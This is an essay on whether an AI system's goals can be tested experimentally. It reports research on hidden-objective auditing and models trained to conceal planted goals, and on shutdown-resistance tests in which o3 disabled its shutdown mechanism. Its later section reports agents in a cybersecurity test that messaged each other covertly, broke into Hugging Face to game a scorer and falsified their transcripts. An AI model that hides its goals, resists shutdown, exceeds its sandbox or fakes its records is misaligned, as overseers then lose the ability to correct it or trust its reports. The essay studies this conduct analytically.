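The goals that worry alignment researchers are the ones developers never announced, which are harder to find than goals in a prompt. According to *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, people used to study the insides of models and claim to understand them better, without a good way to tell whether their tools had taught them anything. One remedy is a planted objective, a goal that researchers train into a model so they can check whether others find it.

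In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it by questioning the model, examining its internal workings and searching its training data. Three succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team did not have.

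A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teams with an AI investigator and provides 56 models for it to examine. The models have 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behavior with either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

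The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and another program checked whether any was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which made the questioned model continue a large variety of text openings written by another AI model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

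One tool adjusted a model's internal activity to make the model more honest. The investigator did worse with this tool, succeeding in 22.3% of runs. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these leads. Without a planted answer to check against, someone could easily have reported a false confession as a discovery.

Planting a hidden behavior in a model gives researchers a known answer for much the same reason that random assignment does. Investigators in a trial know why one group took the pill, because they assigned it at random. Researchers who train only one of two copies of a model likewise know that the training caused any lasting difference between them. People also understood the idea of testing others by hiding something for them to find long before anyone tried to define goal-directedness. Most of the tools in *AuditBench* did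 no better than plain conversation on the hardest models, which shows that methods can do poorly on this kind of test. Planting is therefore a good external test of methods for finding hidden behavior.

Training a model to have a chosen goal is a weaker test of definitions of goals than randomized experiments are of theories of causation, because researchers know how they trained the model but not what it learned. Adams knew how he had trained his rats to press a lever for food, but he still had to make the food unappealing to them to find out whether they were pressing to get it. *AuditBench* describes one of its models as secretly wanting the user to become attached, but its training could only reward conversations that such a model might produce. To test for the goal, an experimenter could have a user mention that this is their last conversation and check whether the model stops trying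 to build a bond. Another model in *AuditBench* only becomes more energetic as a conversation goes on, which few people would call a goal.

Methods that detect planted goals may also fail to detect goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their training was narrow, which probably left clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually from a model's whole training. They don't know which of their 56 models, if any, most resemble the future systems that people will want to audit. Investigators can check whether a drug trial's result holds in another town by running a trial there, but nobody can check a detection method on unplanted goals this way, because nobody knows for certain what those goals are.

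In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers gave models a wish to keep running by training them on single exchanges in which an assistant argues that its continued operation matters. When asked whether it is alive, the assistant answers that it is not alive biologically, but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 longer scenarios with an automated interviewer, and a separate program scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation scored 8 because the model openly advocated for itself, though it did not refuse or deceive.

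In another version of the training answers, the researchers removed the assistant's personal stake, but the assistant still recommended against shutdown and cited the same practical losses. A model that argues against its own replacement on practical grounds might therefore have learned from either version, and its argument alone would not be enough to tell which.

### Models that avoided being switched off

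In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown, though nobody had deliberately trained them to do so. The models were solving a series of mathematics problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a later paper on AI and self-preservation, cites resistance rates of up to 97% when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

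Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that ambiguous instructions had caused the behavior. The model could not both finish the problems and accept a shutdown, and it had not been told which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they rebuilt the setting and changed the wording of the instructions. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

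| What the model read | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The first figure overstates the model's resistance, because the researchers counted any response, including saving its work, as non-compliance unless the model immediately asked for the next problem. The 100% figures don't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no resistance in a thousand runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

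Palisade ran its own follow-up with clearer instructions and still found some resistance to shutdown. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. The researchers concluded that models are very sensitive to wording, and that this setting is too noisy to show whether models have a mild preference for staying on. Some models also seemed to treat the shutdown as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had a warning and still did not comply, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

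The researchers argued that their results made it less likely that models value their own survival for its own sake. One commenter replied that this had never been the main worry, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before its work is finished. On this view, the models reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from finishing but gave more weight to explicit instructions, which may not always happen. Another commenter answered that avoiding a shutdown to finish one task differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce, and that the experiments gave no evidence of such a tendency. The first commenter saw no real difference between the two.

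The last row of the table is the closest thing to an outcome devaluation test in this dispute. A model that resisted shutdown only to finish the problems should stop resisting once they are finished, while a model with a goal of surviving should continue. All three models stopped. But this test can miss a weak survival goal if the model's training to follow instructions outweighs it, just as Heyes and Dickinson's thirsty rats could have had a goal even though their lever pressing didn't change.

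Both commenters accepted the figures and could have predicted the last row. They disagreed about what to call the behavior and what to expect from more capable models, and experiments can test only the second question.

A newer benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues avoids the unfinished task. A model has to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another, and it is told that it is the current software in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If the model exaggerates the cost of switching when it would be replaced and dismisses the same cost when it would be the replacement, the role must explain the difference, because nothing else has changed. But the role may influence the answer without the model wanting anything. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a paper about shifting such preferences, warns that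 choosing to stay on does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

### Removing one reason at a time

The rewording experiments are an example of a more general method. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson tested the motives of several models by changing the documents and instructions they were given. In one case, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

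Its written reasoning mentioned ethics, the law and the investors' interests, so the researchers removed these one at a time. Replacing the review with a harmless one cut the warnings to zero. Removing only the ethical content cut them to 35%, a drop about three times as large as for any other single reason. They fell to around 3% only when the researchers removed several reasons together. The recipient also mattered:

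| Recipient of the email | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

A model whose only goal was to stop the surveillance should have warned the regulator at least as often as the board. The pattern fits better with concern for people whose money was at risk. Ethical content had the largest effect, but the model cited another reason more often, so an investigator who relied on the model's explanation would have ranked its motives wrongly.

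Aditya and Gerson note that it can be hard to tell what a change to the prompt affects. For example, deleting the ethical passages also makes the review shorter and less alarming. They usually had no known answer to check against, so they looked for agreement between different methods. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that if a test setting contains conflicting instructions, investigators often discover the conflict rather than the motive, which is roughly what Google DeepMind concluded about the shutdown tests.

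Courts have long inferred motives from conduct, and people accepted their judgments about intent before anyone had a formal definition of goals. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose adapting the courts' criteria to AI. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and average the five scores. The average hides differences that would matter to a court. A system that scores 3 on every criterion gets the same average as one that scores 4 on three criteria, 3 on coherence and 0 on commitment over time, though the second never sticks to a plan. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the score as a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and report no experiments with it.

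### A motive for an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to get information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, not a copy of the answers.

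They based this on more than a thousand complete transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and on the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The messages showed that the attack grew out of a larger joint effort to fool the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. These agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Stealing the answers would therefore have helped them little, while learning how the scorer worked could have helped a lot.

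This last point is probably the best evidence for the motive, because it doesn't rely on what the agents said. It is like an unplanned devaluation, since the answers had lost most of their value before the attack began and the agents attacked anyway.

The written evidence is not fully reliable, because at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained small falsified passages. However, the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, and when they discussed tampering, they aimed to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

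The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether an agent would have done something even worse under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior. The first question is counterfactual, like Anna's. An investigator who has saved a model and its transcript can restart it repeatedly from the same point, changing one message each time, whereas nobody can take Anna back to the moment before her pill.

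Doing this for hundreds of agents that were influencing each other would be much harder. Investigators would have to build a copy of the situation, because nobody would let the agents attack a real company again. The agents might recognize the copy as a test, as Gemini's reasoning about the shutdown message suggests.

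## What follows if goal-directedness has no external test

Devaluing a rat's pellets, rewording a model's instructions and planting a hidden behavior all reveal something about goals, but none does everything for goals that a randomized trial does for causes. If no procedure ever does, people could draw at least three conclusions, which they often fail to distinguish: that the concept of a goal is defective, that it is sound but progress on it is hard to judge, or that it only needs to be useful for some stated purpose. Scientists have made other concepts precise without anything like a randomized trial, and the reasons they succeeded help us choose between these conclusions.

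### Computability

People followed step-by-step rules for arithmetic for thousands of years without defining what such a rule is. Mathematicians needed a definition after 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. Anyone who found such a procedure could just present it, but proving that none exists requires defining what counts as a procedure.

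In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed a definition that uses the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Alan Turing, working separately in England, started from a clerk calculating on paper. The clerk can distinguish a limited number of symbols, see only a few at once, and be in a limited number of states of mind. Turing described a machine with the same limits and proved that such machines compute exactly the functions that Church's notation can define. Church and Turing each concluded that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist.

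Two definitions can agree because they share a mistake, but the equivalence was not the only evidence. Anyone could have refuted both definitions by finding a function that a clerk can calculate by rule but no Turing machine can compute. Church's student Stephen Kleene tried to find one. He planned to list all the functions that Church's definition covers and build a new one that differs from the first function at 1, from the second at 2, and so on. But a clerk could not follow this recipe, because it requires a list of the definitions that always produce an answer, and no rule generates that list. When Kleene realized this, he became a supporter of Church's definition overnight.

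Computability therefore had a modest external test. People could recognize rule-following before 1936 without any theory, and a counterexample would have shown the definition to be wrong. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers the claim that Turing machines capture everything computable extremely successful, but wonders whether it is about physical reality, the meaning of a word, or a little of both.

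Definitions of goal-directedness have not converged like this, and they disagree even about a thermostat. The closest thing to an equivalence result is a theorem from the 1940s, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. The theorem shows that two descriptions of an ideal chooser are equivalent, but it does not help with a rat that is consistent only on some days. *Toward a Kantian refutation* also quotes a discussion of three properties that researchers call "coherence": how well a single fixed utility function explains the behavior, how well the behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the system avoids undermining itself. One participant wanted a monograph to work out which notions of coherence are equivalent, which tend to occur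 together, and which are independent.

That would be worth doing, but there is reason to expect less convergence than among definitions of computability in 1936. Church and Turing were both trying to capture the functions that a person can calculate by rule. Flint defines optimization by whether a system recovers from disturbances, while Kenton and colleagues define agents by whether they would adapt if their actions had different effects, so the definitions disagree partly because they describe different properties.

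### Information

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published his theory of communication in 1948. He measured the average information per symbol in a message by its entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of a symbol and the sum covers all the symbols. Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. Then

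H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

A code that gives every report the same length needs two binary digits per report. The code 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow needs 1.75 on average. Shannon proved that no code has a lower average if the receiver must be able to recover every report. He also proved that, for any such source, encoding long runs of symbols together can bring the average number of digits per symbol as close to H as one likes.

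He proved a similar result for noisy lines. If a line flips 11% of the digits at random, its capacity is about half a bit per digit, so one can send messages almost without error by using slightly more than two digits for every bit of information, but not by using fewer than two.

Long before 1948, telegraph and telephone companies knew what it cost to send a message, and Shannon's theorems connect entropy to that cost. Shannon also derived the entropy formula from a few plausible conditions, but wrote that its real justification would lie in its consequences.

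In the alignment literature, Yudkowsky's bits measure how hard an outcome is to reach by chance, but a bottle cap can score bits too. MacDermott and colleagues' score has a practical meaning because of Shannon's theorem. The mouse that took the better move 90% of the time scored 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits, so someone who knows this pattern can record its choices with about 0.47 binary digits each instead of one. The choices of a mouse that goes to the cheese out of habit could be recorded just as compactly. Nobody has yet proved a theorem that connects having a goal, as opposed to being predictable, with a quantity people already cared about.

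### Temperature

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang has described how scientists learned to measure temperature when they had no correct thermometer to compare others with. A mercury thermometer and a water thermometer, both marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, agree at those two points, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads below 30. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, one would already need to know the temperature.

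In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault partly solved this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by how much work an ideal engine could extract from heat. This definition does not depend on any particular liquid or gas, and physicists used it to correct gas thermometers.

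On Chang's account, scientists began by trusting their sense of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly matched it, and then trusted the instruments when the two disagreed, as when lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. They improved the concept of temperature and the instruments together. This is a counterexample to the idea that a theory of agency must either succeed by thought alone or be about nothing.

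Researchers could apply Regnault's consistency check to measures of goal-directedness, since it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The results of Kenton and colleagues' method depend on the choice of variables, and those of Orseau and colleagues' method depend on the kinds of agent considered. Everitt and colleagues' score does better, since it ranked language models similarly across tasks. But consistency does not show what an instrument measures. Early air thermometers open to the atmosphere also responded to air pressure. Similarly, a score for goal-directedness might mostly measure how much effort a model has learned to put into its answers.

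### What a capable agent must know

The best candidate for a coding theorem about agents is a result by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings.

They describe the surroundings as a finite set of states, in which action a taken in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A simple goal is to bring about certain states or actions, now, in the next step or at some later time. Goals can form sequences, and alternatives can be joined with "or". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent is a rule that turns a goal and the history so far into an action,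 and it has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent reaches it).

The proof gives the agent a series of dilemmas. Suppose the mouse on the icy floor, which slides the wrong way a quarter of the time, could understand any instruction. An experimenter tells it to try to go right 100 times and either slip at most k times or slip more than k times, and its first move must show which of the two it is aiming for. A mouse that wants to succeed should choose the more likely option, which is "more than k" for k = 24 and "at most k" for k = 25. The experimenter sees the mouse switch at 25 and concludes that the chance of slipping is about 25/100, without looking inside the mouse or testing the ice.

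Richens and colleagues show that the estimate obtained from the agent's choices differs from the true probability P by at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.25 this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

An agent that often fails must still know its surroundings well if it can handle long sequences of steps, but it may know little about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, even an agent that performs perfectly on goals of depth 100 could misjudge that probability by 0.0045, more than four times its true value.

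The result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals one step ahead. If a mouse picks the move more likely to take it to the right, we learn which of its two moves is better, but not whether the chances are 75% and 25% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a useful model from even a perfect agent of this kind.

They also tested their method on trained agents, and the models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, even though the agents strongly violated the assumption about competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In 2024, Richens and Everitt had proved that agents that keep performing well when their surroundings change must have learned an approximate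 causal model of those surroundings.

Like Shannon's, these theorems connect things that people can measure without the theory. An experimenter can count how often an agent reaches its goals. The probabilities in the recovered model describe the effects of actions, so the experimenter can check them by choosing actions at random and recording what happens. If real agents succeeded at long tasks but the models recovered from them were badly wrong, the theorems' description of an agent would not fit those agents.

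The theorems do not show whether a system has a goal, however, because the experimenter supplies it. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives actions from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the actions and the model, and their method derives the model from the actions and the goal. An observer who has only the actions can recover neither the goal nor the model. For example, a mouse that goes right may want cheese and expect it there, or dislike cheese and expect it on the left. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, the theorems help identify a belief only when the desire is already given.

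"World model" also has a narrow meaning here. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers also use it for video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimated probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's choices. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, even though the model would play no part in choosing actions.

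### Does a theory of agents need experiments now?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends working on such theories without running experiments. Agent foundations tries to understand agents in general, mostly through mathematics. Altair writes that he has never thought "what I need now is to run an experiment". In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents from living among them, but lack understanding. The powerful agents he worries about do not exist, and making one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He compares the field to the theory of computation, whose pioneers could make progress without checking with reality once they had the right definition. People also designed programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could run them.

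An anonymous commenter replied that without experiments Altair has "precisely zero means" of finding out that his theories are inappropriate. A proof shows only what follows from its assumptions, so one can prove many theorems about a definition that fits nothing. The commenter added that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. Humans and current AI systems can be studied, and finding out how far they can be treated as agents at all requires data.

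Another commenter, aysja, pointed out that thought experiments and mathematics produced relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The critic answered that all three succeeded only because people later compared them closely with experiments. That is true of relativity, but nobody established Turing's definition by experiment.

Altair then narrowed his claim. He had not meant "experiments" to cover every kind of contact with reality, and he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match it. After a little over three years he had no theory that makes strong claims, so he had nothing to check, and he would not be surprised if getting one took a few more years. When someone compared the field to string theory, which makes hardly any predictions that physicists can test, he said he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The dispute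 is therefore largely about whether to start checking before there is a theory.

Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on Hilbert's problem. Altair said he was not very confident about the point. The correction matters because Turing's definition had to be precise enough to support a proof that no procedure could solve Hilbert's problem. Nobody has posed a comparably clear problem for a definition of agency to solve.

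His comparison is also weak because observers agree on whether a clerk is following a rule but not on whether a rat has a goal. Long familiarity with agents also misled the psychologists who expected practice to turn people's actions into habits. Altair wrote in August 2025 that existing AI models did not show the phenomenon he was studying. That claim is harder to maintain since the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents involved may still be far from what he has in mind.

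Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the discussion, reported using a mathematical ideal of prediction to forecast that language models would do reasonably well on a certain kind of sequence without extra training, and said that they apparently did. He called the connection very loose, and it concerns predicting, not pursuing a goal.

### Checking concepts against each other

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth argues for exact concepts because a stand-in for what people want stops working when they reward it. In his example, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails made tiny useless ones, then made huge useless ones when planners switched to rewarding weight. Wentworth wants concepts that hold up when something clever is looking for loopholes.

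He illustrates this with a device that must not leak secrets by radio. Its designers might require zero correlation between the secret signal and the leaked signal. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who hears 0 knows the secret exactly. On average the leak reveals 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in the secret. If the designers instead require zero mutual information, a quantity from Shannon's theory, no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak.

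Wentworth proposes recognizing such a concept by showing, both mathematically and experimentally, that whatever meets its definition also has the other properties people expect of it. He has also pointed to force, which physicists can measure by how far a spring stretches. They trust the concept because the same force also equals mass times acceleration. Concepts that fit together in many experiments support each other, even if no single experiment settles what any one of them means.

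Checking whether a definition of goal-directedness predicts other properties seems the most promising substitute for a single decisive test. If a definition is right, systems that meet it should withstand disturbances, adapt when their actions have new effects, and find ways around obstacles they have never met. The world-model theorem supplies one link between goal-directedness and another property, and researchers could look for others. Flint's definition does badly by this standard because it includes a marble in a bowl, which withstands disturbances but will not climb over a ridge to reach a lower point.

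Wentworth's method has the same weakness as LaLonde's comparison. When an expected link fails, either of the concepts it connects may be at fault. In mechanics, people could check springs, balances and clocks independently of one another. The method therefore needs at least a few rough measurements of goals that do not depend on the theory, and animal psychology probably has the best ones.

### Momentum and fitness

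In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a mindset he called realism about rationality, which he did not share. He wrote that momentum has a precise equation, and people can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is indispensable to biology, but nobody can look at an organism and write down a simple formula for its fitness, which depends on its whole body and surroundings. He suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. When someone pointed out that people who looked for simple rules had been right about the planets, Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to formalize. People who study happiness or successful companies may learn more by experimenting.

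Ngo has since changed his mind. In a comment on Altair's post, he wrote that he now holds something very close to the view his earlier essay criticized, and that he thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no argument there, so his reversal is weak evidence for either view.

Momentum and fitness differ less in how they can be tested than they may seem to. If "fitness" just meant how many offspring an organism turned out to leave, it would be true by definition that the fittest leave the most. Biologists avoid this by measuring fitness in some generations and using it to predict what happens in others. Suppose one variety of a plant is found to leave 10% more offspring per generation than its rival. If it starts as 1% of the population, it should make up about 54% after 50 generations, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. A utility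 function fitted to a system's past behavior can also make wrong predictions when circumstances change.

*We are confused about agency* reaches a view close to Ngo's old one by comparing agency to life. Living things share principles such as evolution but use many different mechanisms, and the essay's author likewise expects no clean theory of agents with limited time and computing power. One commenter objected that such a theory must become the theory of ideal agents as those limits disappear. The author replied that this restricts what a clean theory could look like but doesn't show that one exists. Another commenter said that a biologist in 1800 might also have thought the basic concepts were already in place. Neither side described a finding that would change its mind.

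### When a goal is only a good description

Saying that a system has a goal means that a certain model predicts it well, according to a view associated with Dennett and with Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that goals lie in the eye of the beholder. On this view, there is no further fact to test. Dawid said something similar about counterfactuals.

Experiments are still useful on this view, because a model can predict badly and a test such as devaluation can show that it does. The view only rules out a difference between descriptions that agree about every situation anyone could arrange.

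The view does not justify dismissing disagreements that observation has not settled yet, though. Suppose an AI system has always followed instructions. One person says that it wants to obey, and another says that it wants to avoid being retrained and obeys because it is being watched. Both descriptions fit the whole record equally well, but they imply different behavior if the system were certain that nobody was watching. One of them could therefore be wrong about the system, and the people relying on it would want to know which.

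### Three different conclusions

The lack of an external test is weak evidence that the concept of a goal is defective. Disagreement about whether thermostats have goals is also weak evidence, since biologists still argue about whether viruses are alive without doubting that dogs are. Finding that the abilities people group under "having a goal" are unrelated would be stronger evidence. The rats given a memory-disrupting drug are a small sign of this, since they seemed to pass one of Heyes and Dickinson's two tests but not the other. If such splits proved common, researchers might do better to study the separate abilities and drop the general concept, much as doctors stopped using "fever" as the name of a disease once they could tell malaria from typhoid.

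Those who think the concept is sound and progress is merely hard to judge have to explain how anyone could tell if they were wrong. Progress would be slow whether the problem was hard or hopeless. Soares admitted in 2018 that people had to judge MIRI's work mostly by abstract arguments, and seven years later Altair still had no theory to check. According to *We are confused about agency*, MIRI has since moved its focus to education and communication, but organizations change course for many reasons, so this doesn't settle the matter. The claim would be easier to assess if researchers said in advance what they expected to achieve, such as a proof that two separately motivated definitions are equivalent, or a theorem with a consequence that someone else could measure. Failing to deliver it would then count against them.

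A concept is much easier to check if it only has to be useful for a stated purpose. Shannon's theory ignores what messages mean, but that doesn't matter for sending them efficiently. Adam Shimi, who has worked on defining goal-directedness, recommends keeping the intended uses in mind because of a mistake he made himself. He warns against rushing to a formula and then studying the formula instead of the idea it was meant to capture. He writes that researchers from mathematical backgrounds are especially prone to this because equations feel more like progress than talk does, and that they may prefer an elegant or very general definition to an accurate one. Wentworth, who had pointed out the problem in one of Shimi's definitions, thinks researchers should work through at least three quite different uses of a concept before trying to unify them.

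The purpose has to be specific enough that a definition could fail to serve it. One example is predicting whether a model will keep working on a task after the user cancels it, which an experimenter can check in an afternoon. A definition that passes may be useless for another purpose. Everitt and colleagues' score, for instance, covers only goals that someone gave the model, whereas Soares worries about goals that nobody intended, in situations that may not have arisen yet. A definition that works well on today's tests would help with that worry only if it also held in those situations. Showing that it does requires either a theory of why it should or observations that people may not be able to make safely.
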